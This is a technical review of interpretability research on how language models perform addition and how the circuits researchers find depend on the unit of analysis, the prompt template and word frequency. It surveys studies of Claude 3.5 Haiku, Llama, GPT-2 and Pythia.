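### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied addition in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features instead of neurons as their units of analysis. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that uses these features to approximate the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and each can contribute to several layers. The largest version for this model had 30 million features and a normalised error of about 22%, so the approximation was rough.

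For 36 + 59, the features formed two main kinds of path:

- **Approximate size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that particular pair of endings, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together they single out 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the approximate path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The researchers pointed out that 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had counted the remaining 9 twice. But the same reasoning doesn't explain why the model answered 91 when they suppressed "ends in 9", since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiment is much better at showing that the paths are separate than at explaining what a damaged path produces.

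The feature for "6 + 9" also works outside written sums. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which is 1959 + 36. The feature was active there, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is fairly good evidence that the model can reuse the feature in different contexts.

Whether the two paths are one algorithm or two heuristics depends on how accurate the estimate is. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit is always the right answer. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 gives 95, but an estimate of 89 gives 85. This procedure can be stated in one sentence and needs no carrying. When the estimate is too far off, the answer should be off by 10,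 which is the most common kind of error that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J.

The combination therefore looks more like an algorithm than either path alone. The approximate path consists of many features with overlapping ranges, and nothing in the design guarantees an error below 5. The Anthropic researchers described the result as several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent program. They noted that their two paths resemble high- and low-precision versions of the circles, although some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 95, have no simple description as waves.

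Part of this finding follows from the form of the units. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Suppose one such feature receives the two numbers as separate inputs and should fire only when they sum to 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems contain the same numbers in the same places. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5. So features of this kind need an intermediate step to detect a sum, such as a feature for each pair of endings.

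This restriction would lead one to expect the "addition table" in the transcoder. A neuron in Llama that multiplies two factors doesn't face this restriction, and a transcoder trained on Llama might show a table where the neurons multiply.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Researchers turned to learned features because they thought each neuron responded to too many unrelated things to be a useful unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by comparing neurons with the features learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of features, with only a few active at once. If neurons are poor units, a circuit should need many more neurons than features.

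The task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent", and choose the right verb form in harder cases such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it. They measured the circuit's faithfulness, and also ablated the circuit to check that little of the preference remained.

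They ranked the units by an estimate of how much each one affects the answer:

score = (a − a′) × (change in m per unit of activation)

Here a is the unit's activation on the original sentence, a′ is its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural, and m is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. If a neuron's activation goes from 1 to 3, and each increase of 1 adds 0.2 to m, its score is 0.4.

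The effect of a further increase in activation changes between a′ and a, so integrated gradients, the usual method, averages it over several steps. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, then tried RelP, which needs only one backward calculation through the model. RelP holds the attention weights and some other non-linear parts fixed at their values for that sentence, so that most of the remaining calculation is linear. They used RelP only to choose the units and ran the tests on the original model.

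About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of those coordinates. Two Gemma 2 models showed a similar pattern.

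This is a good answer to the claim that neurons are hopeless units, but it only partly answers the worry about heuristics, because a small circuit can still consist of fragments and agreement is a much simpler task than arithmetic. Even a small circuit may also be hard for a person to read. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons, then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the Anthropic team's transcoder features for the same question, and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. But they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

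They also tested addition in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose contribution to the output distinguished sums ending in that digit from the rest almost perfectly or very well. As a control, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one neuron for 2, one for 5 and essentially none for the others. If the search turned up rules regardless of what the neurons did, it would have found neurons for the other numbers too. The last digit is the remainder after division by 10, and 2, 5 and 10 are also periods in the helix formula.

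The neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that some of them may track the approximate sum instead. Their published scores allow a small version of the test for waves. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a neuron contributes more on a random problem with the right tens digit than on a random problem without it. Chance is 0.5. Of the 1,000 problems whose sum has a 4 in the tens place, 455 have a sum in the 40s and 545 in the 140s. A neuron that contributed only in the 140s would score about 0.77:

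0.545 × 1 + 0.455 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77

Neuron 568 in layer 22 scored 0.965, so it must contribute in both the 40s and the 140s. Neuron 11837 in layer 20 scored above 0.92 for both 3 and 4. It seems to have a broad peak across the 30s and 40s that repeats 100 later, which looks more like a wave than a rule for one digit. The scores can't distinguish between the accounts for tens digits of 8 or 9, because nearly all such sums are below 100, so a single range would also score above 0.9.

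At least some neurons that help with the size of the answer therefore follow a pattern that repeats every 100. This doesn't show that the range neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study do the same, since the two studies used different versions of the model, different numbers and different ways to choose neurons.

### Learned features that change between training runs

Switching to learned features doesn't remove the problem, because the features depend on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Two runs should have shared nearly all their features if the model had one true set of features and autoencoders reliably found it.

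*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a method can recover the true features only if its runs agree, since features that change from run to run can't all belong to a unique list. Agreement isn't sufficient, because a method can make the same mistake every time. A readable label doesn't show that a feature is a true one either, because automatic methods can produce plausible explanations even for random features.

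The disagreement may be less serious than it looks from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that unstable features differ individually between training runs but together span much the same subspace, or set of directions. For example, positions in the plane of the circle with period 5 can be described with five arrows, with ten, or with two at right angles. Separate training runs might produce different arrows that span the same plane. If features for addition behave like this, the plane is a better unit of analysis than any single arrow. But the study looked at autoencoder features in general, not at arithmetic.

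McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, described a model's activations as symbols paired with roles, so that 4 − 7 would be a 4 in the first position and a 7 in the second. On tasks that included arithmetic, they replaced the activations with ones built from these pairs using a single equation, and the model's behaviour changed little. This is evidence about how the model stores a problem, but it doesn't show how the model gets from there to an answer. Some researchers also divide up a model's weights instead of its activations.

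### Testing whether the unit matters

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against adjacent levels. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the wider group of neurons also carries the calculation, and those who find a pattern across a group should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain it.

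For addition, a fair test would keep the model, the sums and the measure of success fixed and change only the unit of analysis. Researchers would describe the same layers once as separate rules and once as circles or digit groups. Each description would have to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, on sums not used to build it. The finding would depend on the unit if a few group variables predicted the model's behaviour as well as a long list of separate rules did, but not if the group description failed wherever the rules and the waves disagree, as they do from 250 to 280.

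*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) shows how to do the causal part. For small models trained on modular arithmetic, the researchers recorded the MLP activations for every pair of numbers and split them into repeating patterns. The models still solved the task when the researchers kept only the average and five of these patterns. They didn't expect the same patterns to work for choosing the larger of two numbers, because that task depends on order rather than remainders. A range rule also depends on order, so if keeping only the repeating patterns in Llama's MLP layers made its answers wrong by multiples of 100, the range neurons would be supplying information that the repeating patterns lack.

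The existing studies don't meet this standard, because they change the model, the range of numbers and the measure as well as the unit of analysis. They do make it unlikely that the heuristics are simply a product of looking at neurons, since partial rules about size and last digits appear both in Llama's neurons and in Claude's transcoder features. The evidence that the rules lack any larger organisation is weaker. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama look like separate remainder rules when examined one at a time, but groups of them write positions on circles. Nobody has yet published the equivalent comparison for neurons that respond to a range in the middle of the scale.

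## How circuits change with the wording of the prompt

Most of the experiments so far used prompts with a fixed form, such as "226 − 68 =". Researchers usually generate them from a template, a fixed wording with slots for names, numbers or other items. The circuit they find may depend on the template as well as on the units they use to divide up the model. If the circuit depends on the template, it may not explain how the model does the same task when the wording changes.

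### One circuit from many prompts

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the procedure that most circuit studies follow. It works on edges, which are connections between two components, such as an attention head and a later MLP layer:

1. For each prompt, score every edge by how much the model's answer changes when that edge carries its value from an altered prompt.
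2. Average each edge's score over all the prompts.
3. Keep the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 0.8.

Circuit-finding methods differ mainly in how they score edges. Patching every edge in turn is slow, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about a million. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A refinement, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, averaged over several steps. All these methods average over the prompts and return one circuit.

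An invented example shows what the averaging can hide. Suppose half of the prompts are of type A and half of type B, and the model handles the two types differently:

| Edge | Score on type A | Score on type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the circuit is limited to two edges, it will include edges 1 and 2, although no prompt uses both, and leave out edge 3, which every prompt uses. If only 5% of the prompts were of type B, edge 2 would average 0.05 and be left out, so the circuit would miss how the model handles those prompts.

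A high faithfulness score doesn't reveal the problem. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks on purpose. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which each prompt lists objects and their boxes, and the model has to name the object in one box. With medicine in box D and a rose in box C, for example, it should continue "Box D contains the" with "medicine". They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 5% of the model's edges, from 600 prompts of one task or an equal mixture of both. A negative faithfulness means that the circuit does worse than having no circuit at all:

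| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for it. The mixed circuit mostly combines parts of the other two, with 28% of its edges appearing in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It does just as well on addition with fewer than half of the addition circuit's edges, which also suggests that circuits of this size contain many unnecessary edges.

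The same thing happened in GPT-2 small with IOI and a task of continuing repeated sequences, even when Rai and colleagues patched each edge directly instead of relying on gradients. But it doesn't happen with every mixture. When they used plain EAP on addition and entity binding, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so in effect it captured only addition.

### The indirect object circuit on longer prompts

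An earlier test of the best-known circuit, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, gave a more reassuring result. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which the circuit's supposed algorithm, eliminating the repeated name, should fail. In one variant, DoubleIO, they added a short remark such as "Mary was happy" to the usual prompt, so that both names occur twice and the algorithm would eliminate both. In another, TripleIO, the correct name occurs three times.

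GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name in about 89% of DoubleIO prompts. More surprisingly, the original circuit did better than the full model, as the logit differences between the right and wrong names show:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage to the way researchers test circuits, which is to mean-ablate every path outside the circuit. The original circuit lets the duplicate token heads receive information only from the second "John", so they can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit therefore always suppresses "John" and gets the right answer. In the full model, some of these heads attend about equally to the two repeated names. The circuit's good performance on the new prompts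 was thus an artefact, which the paper calls "S2 Hacking" (S2 is the second mention of the subject).

They then looked for new circuits for the longer prompts. These used the same 26 heads as the original, with 10 more edges for DoubleIO and 20 more for TripleIO. Edge overlap with the original circuit (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit) was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. They concluded that the model reuses its circuit and only adds inputs to it.

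Some of that overlap comes from the procedure, which started with the original circuit and restored missing paths. But the researchers also measured the effects of all the other heads in the model and found none that needed adding. The new circuits recovered only about 77% of the full model's logit difference, so they leave out part of what the model does. An early sign that wording matters was that the model did better when the correct name came first in the sentence, a difference that a circuit averaged over both name orders can't show. Head 2 in layer 2 attended mostly to whichever name came first.

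### A circuit for every prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoided the averaging in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, identifies what makes a head attend to a particular token. It splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along a particular direction, and ranks these by their effect on the head's attention. It then removes them, starting with the largest effect, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become the circuit's edges. The method then repeats this for the heads that sent the signals. It needs only one run of the model and no altered prompt, but it can't trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal.

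The researchers wrote 3,000 IOI prompts using 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name comes first in ABBA prompts ("Mary and John … John gave") and second in BABA prompts ("John and Mary … John gave"). They traced the prompts that each model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many edges and directions they shared.

The circuits grouped differently in each model. In GPT-2 small, they split cleanly into one cluster for each name order, and the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that matched the wordings, with little sign of the name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they separated somewhat by name order, but several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings.

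In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit for each name order. Head 9 in layer 5 received almost the same signals in both circuits. Some information took a different route: signals to head 2 in layer 3 in one circuit closely matched signals to head 7 in layer 4 in the other. But head 9 in layer 9, one of the original name mover heads, received signals pointing in partly opposite directions in the two circuits.

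Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". A matching signal at the word "to" makes the name mover attend to "Kelly". In the ABBA prompt, where the correct name comes first, this signal is absent and the name mover relies on more general cues about repeated structures. The researchers see these as different mechanisms for finding the name.

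The opposite signals could also be two values of one variable in a single algorithm. In the original account of the circuit, the S-inhibition heads rely on a record of the repeated name's position, which should change when the names swap places. The descriptions of the signals don't show which reading is right, because they come from an automatic method that found an acceptable description for only 63% of GPT-2's signals. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

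Separate clusters can also reflect small differences. In Pythia-160M, the typical circuits for "were working at the" and "were commuting to the" were nearly the same. The main difference was that one head was active in an additional place for the second wording, probably because that prompt contains "to" twice and the model has to distinguish them.

The clusters were also sharper when the researchers compared circuits by their edges and directions than when they compared only heads and MLP layers. This helps reconcile their findings with those of Nainani and colleagues, since a model can use the same heads for two prompts while passing different information between those heads.

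### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model. They wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four wordings and both name orders in each language. The model used mostly the same heads and MLP layers in all four languages, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. The circuits clustered first by name order, then by language.

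Spanish and Portuguese circuits were mixed together more than the others, so the researchers compared the average distance between two languages' circuits with published measures of how different the languages are. The correlation was 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry. In Gemma-2 2B, where the circuits clustered by language but not by name order, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

Four languages make only six pairs, so these correlations are weak evidence despite their size. Related languages also tend to have similar sentence structures, so the result could be a larger version of the wording effect in Pythia.

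### How much circuits vary by chance

Two samples of prompts from the same template can give different circuits, so researchers need to know how large this noise is before they attribute a difference to the wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the noise to how EAP-IG scores edges. The method multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient, as if the activation changed by the same amount at every step.

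Suppose an edge's activation rises by 0.9 in one step, when the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the next, when the gradient is 0. The output changes by 0.9, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives the edge a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. CEAP instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, so the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

For each of three tasks in four models, circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts were compared within each template. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. CEAP therefore often makes the choice of edges more stable without necessarily giving a better circuit.

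### Two groups of agreement sentences

The template still affected which circuit was found when the scoring was better. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts followed 15 templates, each with a singular and a plural version. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in IOI.

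The split may be due to the position of the noun that determines the verb. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, where the model predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the noun comes near the start, so attention heads have to move information about it to the last word.

Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits for these two prompts, which had an edge overlap of only 0.13. They measured the probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one:

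| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

They took the negative score as a sign that using a circuit from another template can push the model in the wrong direction. But in this test, all edges outside the circuit keep their values from the altered prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so even a circuit that did nothing would be expected to give a negative score. Without the score for the altered prompt alone, the result shows that the circuit failed but not that it pushed the model in the wrong direction. The swap worked fairly well in the other direction, despite the low overlap.

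The researchers argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", given the template effect and the endless ways people can express a task. If so, nobody could be sure that changing a known circuit would have the intended effect on a new wording. They add that a model with separate circuits for different templates is using redundant algorithms where one should be enough.

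The argument also needs the premise that new wordings keep producing new circuits, since a task could have endless wordings but only a few circuits. In the paper's own agreement experiment, 15 sentence patterns fell into only two groups. If new patterns nearly always joined one of these groups, a researcher could explain the task with two circuits. The results do show that researchers can't assume this in advance, and the paper acknowledges that the field has no principled way to predict which templates will share a circuit.

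Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training would help. In sparse models, training forces most of the weights to be zero, which makes task circuits smaller and might push a model to use one circuit for every template. They used published models trained on computer code and two Python tasks, closing a quotation with the right kind of mark and choosing what follows "else" or "elif". The table gives the average edge overlap between circuits from different templates, with 5.2% of the edges in each circuit:

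| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million non-zero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million non-zero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Sparsity gave no benefit in the fairest comparison, which is between the ordinary model and the one with 3.7 million non-zero weights, because they perform most similarly. Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of non-zero weights fell, but it rose about as much between the two unrelated tasks as between the quotation templates. The models may have been using the same few parts for everything, so the researchers found no strong evidence that sparsity merges the circuits for one task.

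### Testing circuits on reworded prompts

Edge overlap is an indirect measure, because circuits can share few edges and still do the same job. Rai and colleagues used a more direct test, finding a circuit with one version of a task and measuring its faithfulness on another. They made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the complexity (such as three people instead of two), the syntax (such as passive instead of active) or the vocabulary (such as "Person X" instead of a name). Each comparison changed only one of these.

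A circuit transferred if it did about as well on the new prompts as the circuit found with those prompts. To decide what counted as "about as well", the researchers resampled the 200 test prompts and measured how much faithfulness varied by chance, typically by up to 0.056. They tested 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
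|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

About three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task. One of its largest failures was in Qwen, with lists of eight objects in boxes. The circuit found with questions about the eighth object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but the circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on them. The eighth-object circuit also did well on questions about the first object, so the model may use much the same mechanism for both, plus something extra for the end of the list.

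One-way transfer can also mean that one circuit is better than the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found with BABA prompts scored 0.89 on IOI prompts with an extra sentence, while the circuit found with the extra-sentence prompts scored 0.56 on them. The allowance for chance covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, and Wu and colleagues showed that this second choice can change the result. Some of the 86 one-way cases may therefore reflect errors in finding the circuits more than different mechanisms.

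Name order in GPT-2 small is one of these cases. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the BABA circuit. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit scored 0.55, almost as much as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. This partly supports the split that Franco and colleagues found, although the two circuits work about equally well on ABBA prompts.

Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of these pairs come from replacing names with letters in IOI, one in each model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, while the circuit for letters scored 0.83. But a transfer can fail this test by a small margin. In another of the seven pairs, Qwen's circuit for questions about the eighth object scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, while the circuit for the fourth scored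 0.98.

Two circuits found with separate halves of the same set of prompts had an edge overlap of 0.58, while two random sets of edges would have an overlap of 0.026. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer at all. Much of the difference in edges would therefore be there without any change in wording, and overlap is a weak predictor of whether a circuit will transfer.

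Arithmetic shows this most clearly. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" had an edge overlap of only 0.35, but each worked almost perfectly on the other's prompts. No arithmetic circuit lost more than about 0.03 on reworded prompts, and no pair failed in both directions. This fits Naganna and colleagues' finding that many heuristic neurons work across equations, word problems and code. However, Rai and colleagues tested only five pairs in one model, and their components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, so a circuit could pass this test even if its layers used different neurons for different wordings.

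### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose a simple change to the standard method, sorting the prompts into groups before averaging and then finding a circuit for each group. They tried to automate the sorting by clustering prompts with similar edge scores. In the invented example, prompts that rely on edge 1 would go into one group and those that rely on edge 2 into another.

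In all three mixtures of unrelated tasks tested, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The results within a single task were less clear. For the seven pairs with no transfer, at least 87% of the prompts went into clusters dominated by their own version of the task, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of these pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly specialised in different versions. Random groups produced some specialisation in two pairs.

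For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The researchers also had to set the number of clusters within each task by hand, because the automatic choice produced too many. They therefore treat a cluster as a hypothesis that its prompts share a mechanism. To test it, a researcher has to examine what the prompts have in common and work out what the circuit does.

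## When different-looking circuits do the same computation

Some of the choices a circuit-finding method makes are nearly arbitrary. Suppose a model has two routes for passing a name to its output, and either one is enough. Removing one route changes little, so a method that tests edges one at a time can drop it and keep the other. A slightly different set of prompts could reverse the choice, and the two circuits would share fewer edges even though the model worked the same way both times. Low edge overlap between the circuits found for two wordings is therefore not enough to show that the model uses two mechanisms.

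### Copying rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the task and prompt layout fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the models' training text, or from a control mixture.

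The researchers found circuits with ACDC, a method that removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. They ran it three times per condition, with new words each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

At first, the circuits seemed to depend partly on word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the difference was small. In the largest model, edge overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation occurred within bands.

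The circuits also shared a common core. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Makou and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes, so ACDC finds different ones each time. Edges found in only one condition gave zero accuracy by themselves, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs for that condition.

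In another test, the researchers added a band's extra edges to the strict core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The added edges seem to include some that several conditions share, because the gains match the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuits, although the paper describes these edges as found in only one condition. Shared edges should transfer well anyway, so this test is weaker evidence than the test of the common core.

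Two results are consistent with real differences between word-frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits for rare words got 92% of common-word prompts right, but circuits for common words got only 72% of rare-word prompts right. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even so, a researcher who looked only at common words would have found a circuit that was incomplete for rare ones.

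The extra edges also helped their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. The researchers consider this an artefact because it disappeared when they set the ablated activations to zero. But zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so an advantage could hardly have shown up there. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant.

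### Keeping a head's other connections

The result depends on how strictly researchers test a circuit. Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, and the circuit contains only the edge from A to B. In an edge-level evaluation, B receives A's normal output, while C and D receive A's output from an altered prompt. In a source-level evaluation, all three receive the normal output because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. Information can then flow from A to C and D, even though the circuit leaves out those edges.

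The strict core's accuracy was 12–62% at edge level and 51–99% at source level. The gap grew from 22 points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. A researcher who ran only a source-level test would have thought the largest model's strict core was nearly complete. Source-level tests also make transfer look easier, because circuits with different edges often contain the same heads.

### A task with two known mechanisms

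A test that finds no difference between mechanisms is useful only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word that came after it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

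Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs there did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew that each of these six models had two different mechanisms before they looked for any circuits.

The same methods gave a very different result. Edge overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between runs, but the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other.

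This is good evidence that the methods can detect a large difference. It doesn't show whether they can detect a small one, because copying from the prompt and recalling a table are very different mechanisms. A pretrained model might use mechanisms that differ much less when it answers two wordings of the same question.

### What the copying study did not test

Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at a prompt's last position with the one from another prompt, from either the same band or a different one, and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But these results are from the layer where swaps worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and close to it in the other two. By then the residual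 stream already holds the answer, so a swap should succeed however the model computed it.

The circuits were also defined too coarsely to show some kinds of specialisation. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different places in the prompt without the researchers detecting it. The researchers also did not look at features inside a component, so they could have missed differences like the one Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where the same head received partly opposite signals for different name orders.

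A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, although rare-word circuits were not consistently larger this time. One of the five models, Pythia-410M, had a statistically significant own-band advantage of 1.9 points. Both tasks show how misleading edge overlap can be, but they varied only word frequency and kept the sentence pattern fixed, so they don't show that changes of wording are harmless.

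### Arithmetic as equations, word problems and code

Naganna and colleagues varied the wording much more than most template studies do. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code. The form affected accuracy a good deal. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplication problems correctly when they were written as equations, 65% as word problems and 97% as code.

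For each form, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer, then took the neurons that ranked highly in all three. They tested this shared set in two ways:

- **Keep-only:** they mean-ablated every other neuron in those layers. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model when they built the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each form.
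- **Knockout:** they ablated only the shared neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

They then looked for calculations that the model got right in one form, such as code, but wrong in another, such as an equation. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this repaired more than 97% of the failed equations, using neurons shared among roughly the top 50 per layer. For multiplication, it repaired 80–85%. For division, it repaired about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results varied more when they came from code. Copying random neurons repaired almost nothing.

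Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment supports part of this. Later layers can evidently use the copied activations whichever form they came from, so the three forms share a way of representing the answer. But a linear probe could read the answer from layer 19 onwards in all three forms, and many of the copied activations come from later layers than that, so they may have carried over an answer that the successful run had already computed. The failed run could still have gone wrong much earlier, for instance by misreading the problem.

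The neurons' roles were also less constant than their importance. The researchers labelled each shared neuron with types of heuristic, such as "range of the result" or "digit pattern in an operand", separately for each form. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same set of types in all three forms:

| Operation | Same types in all three forms | Expected by chance |
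|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

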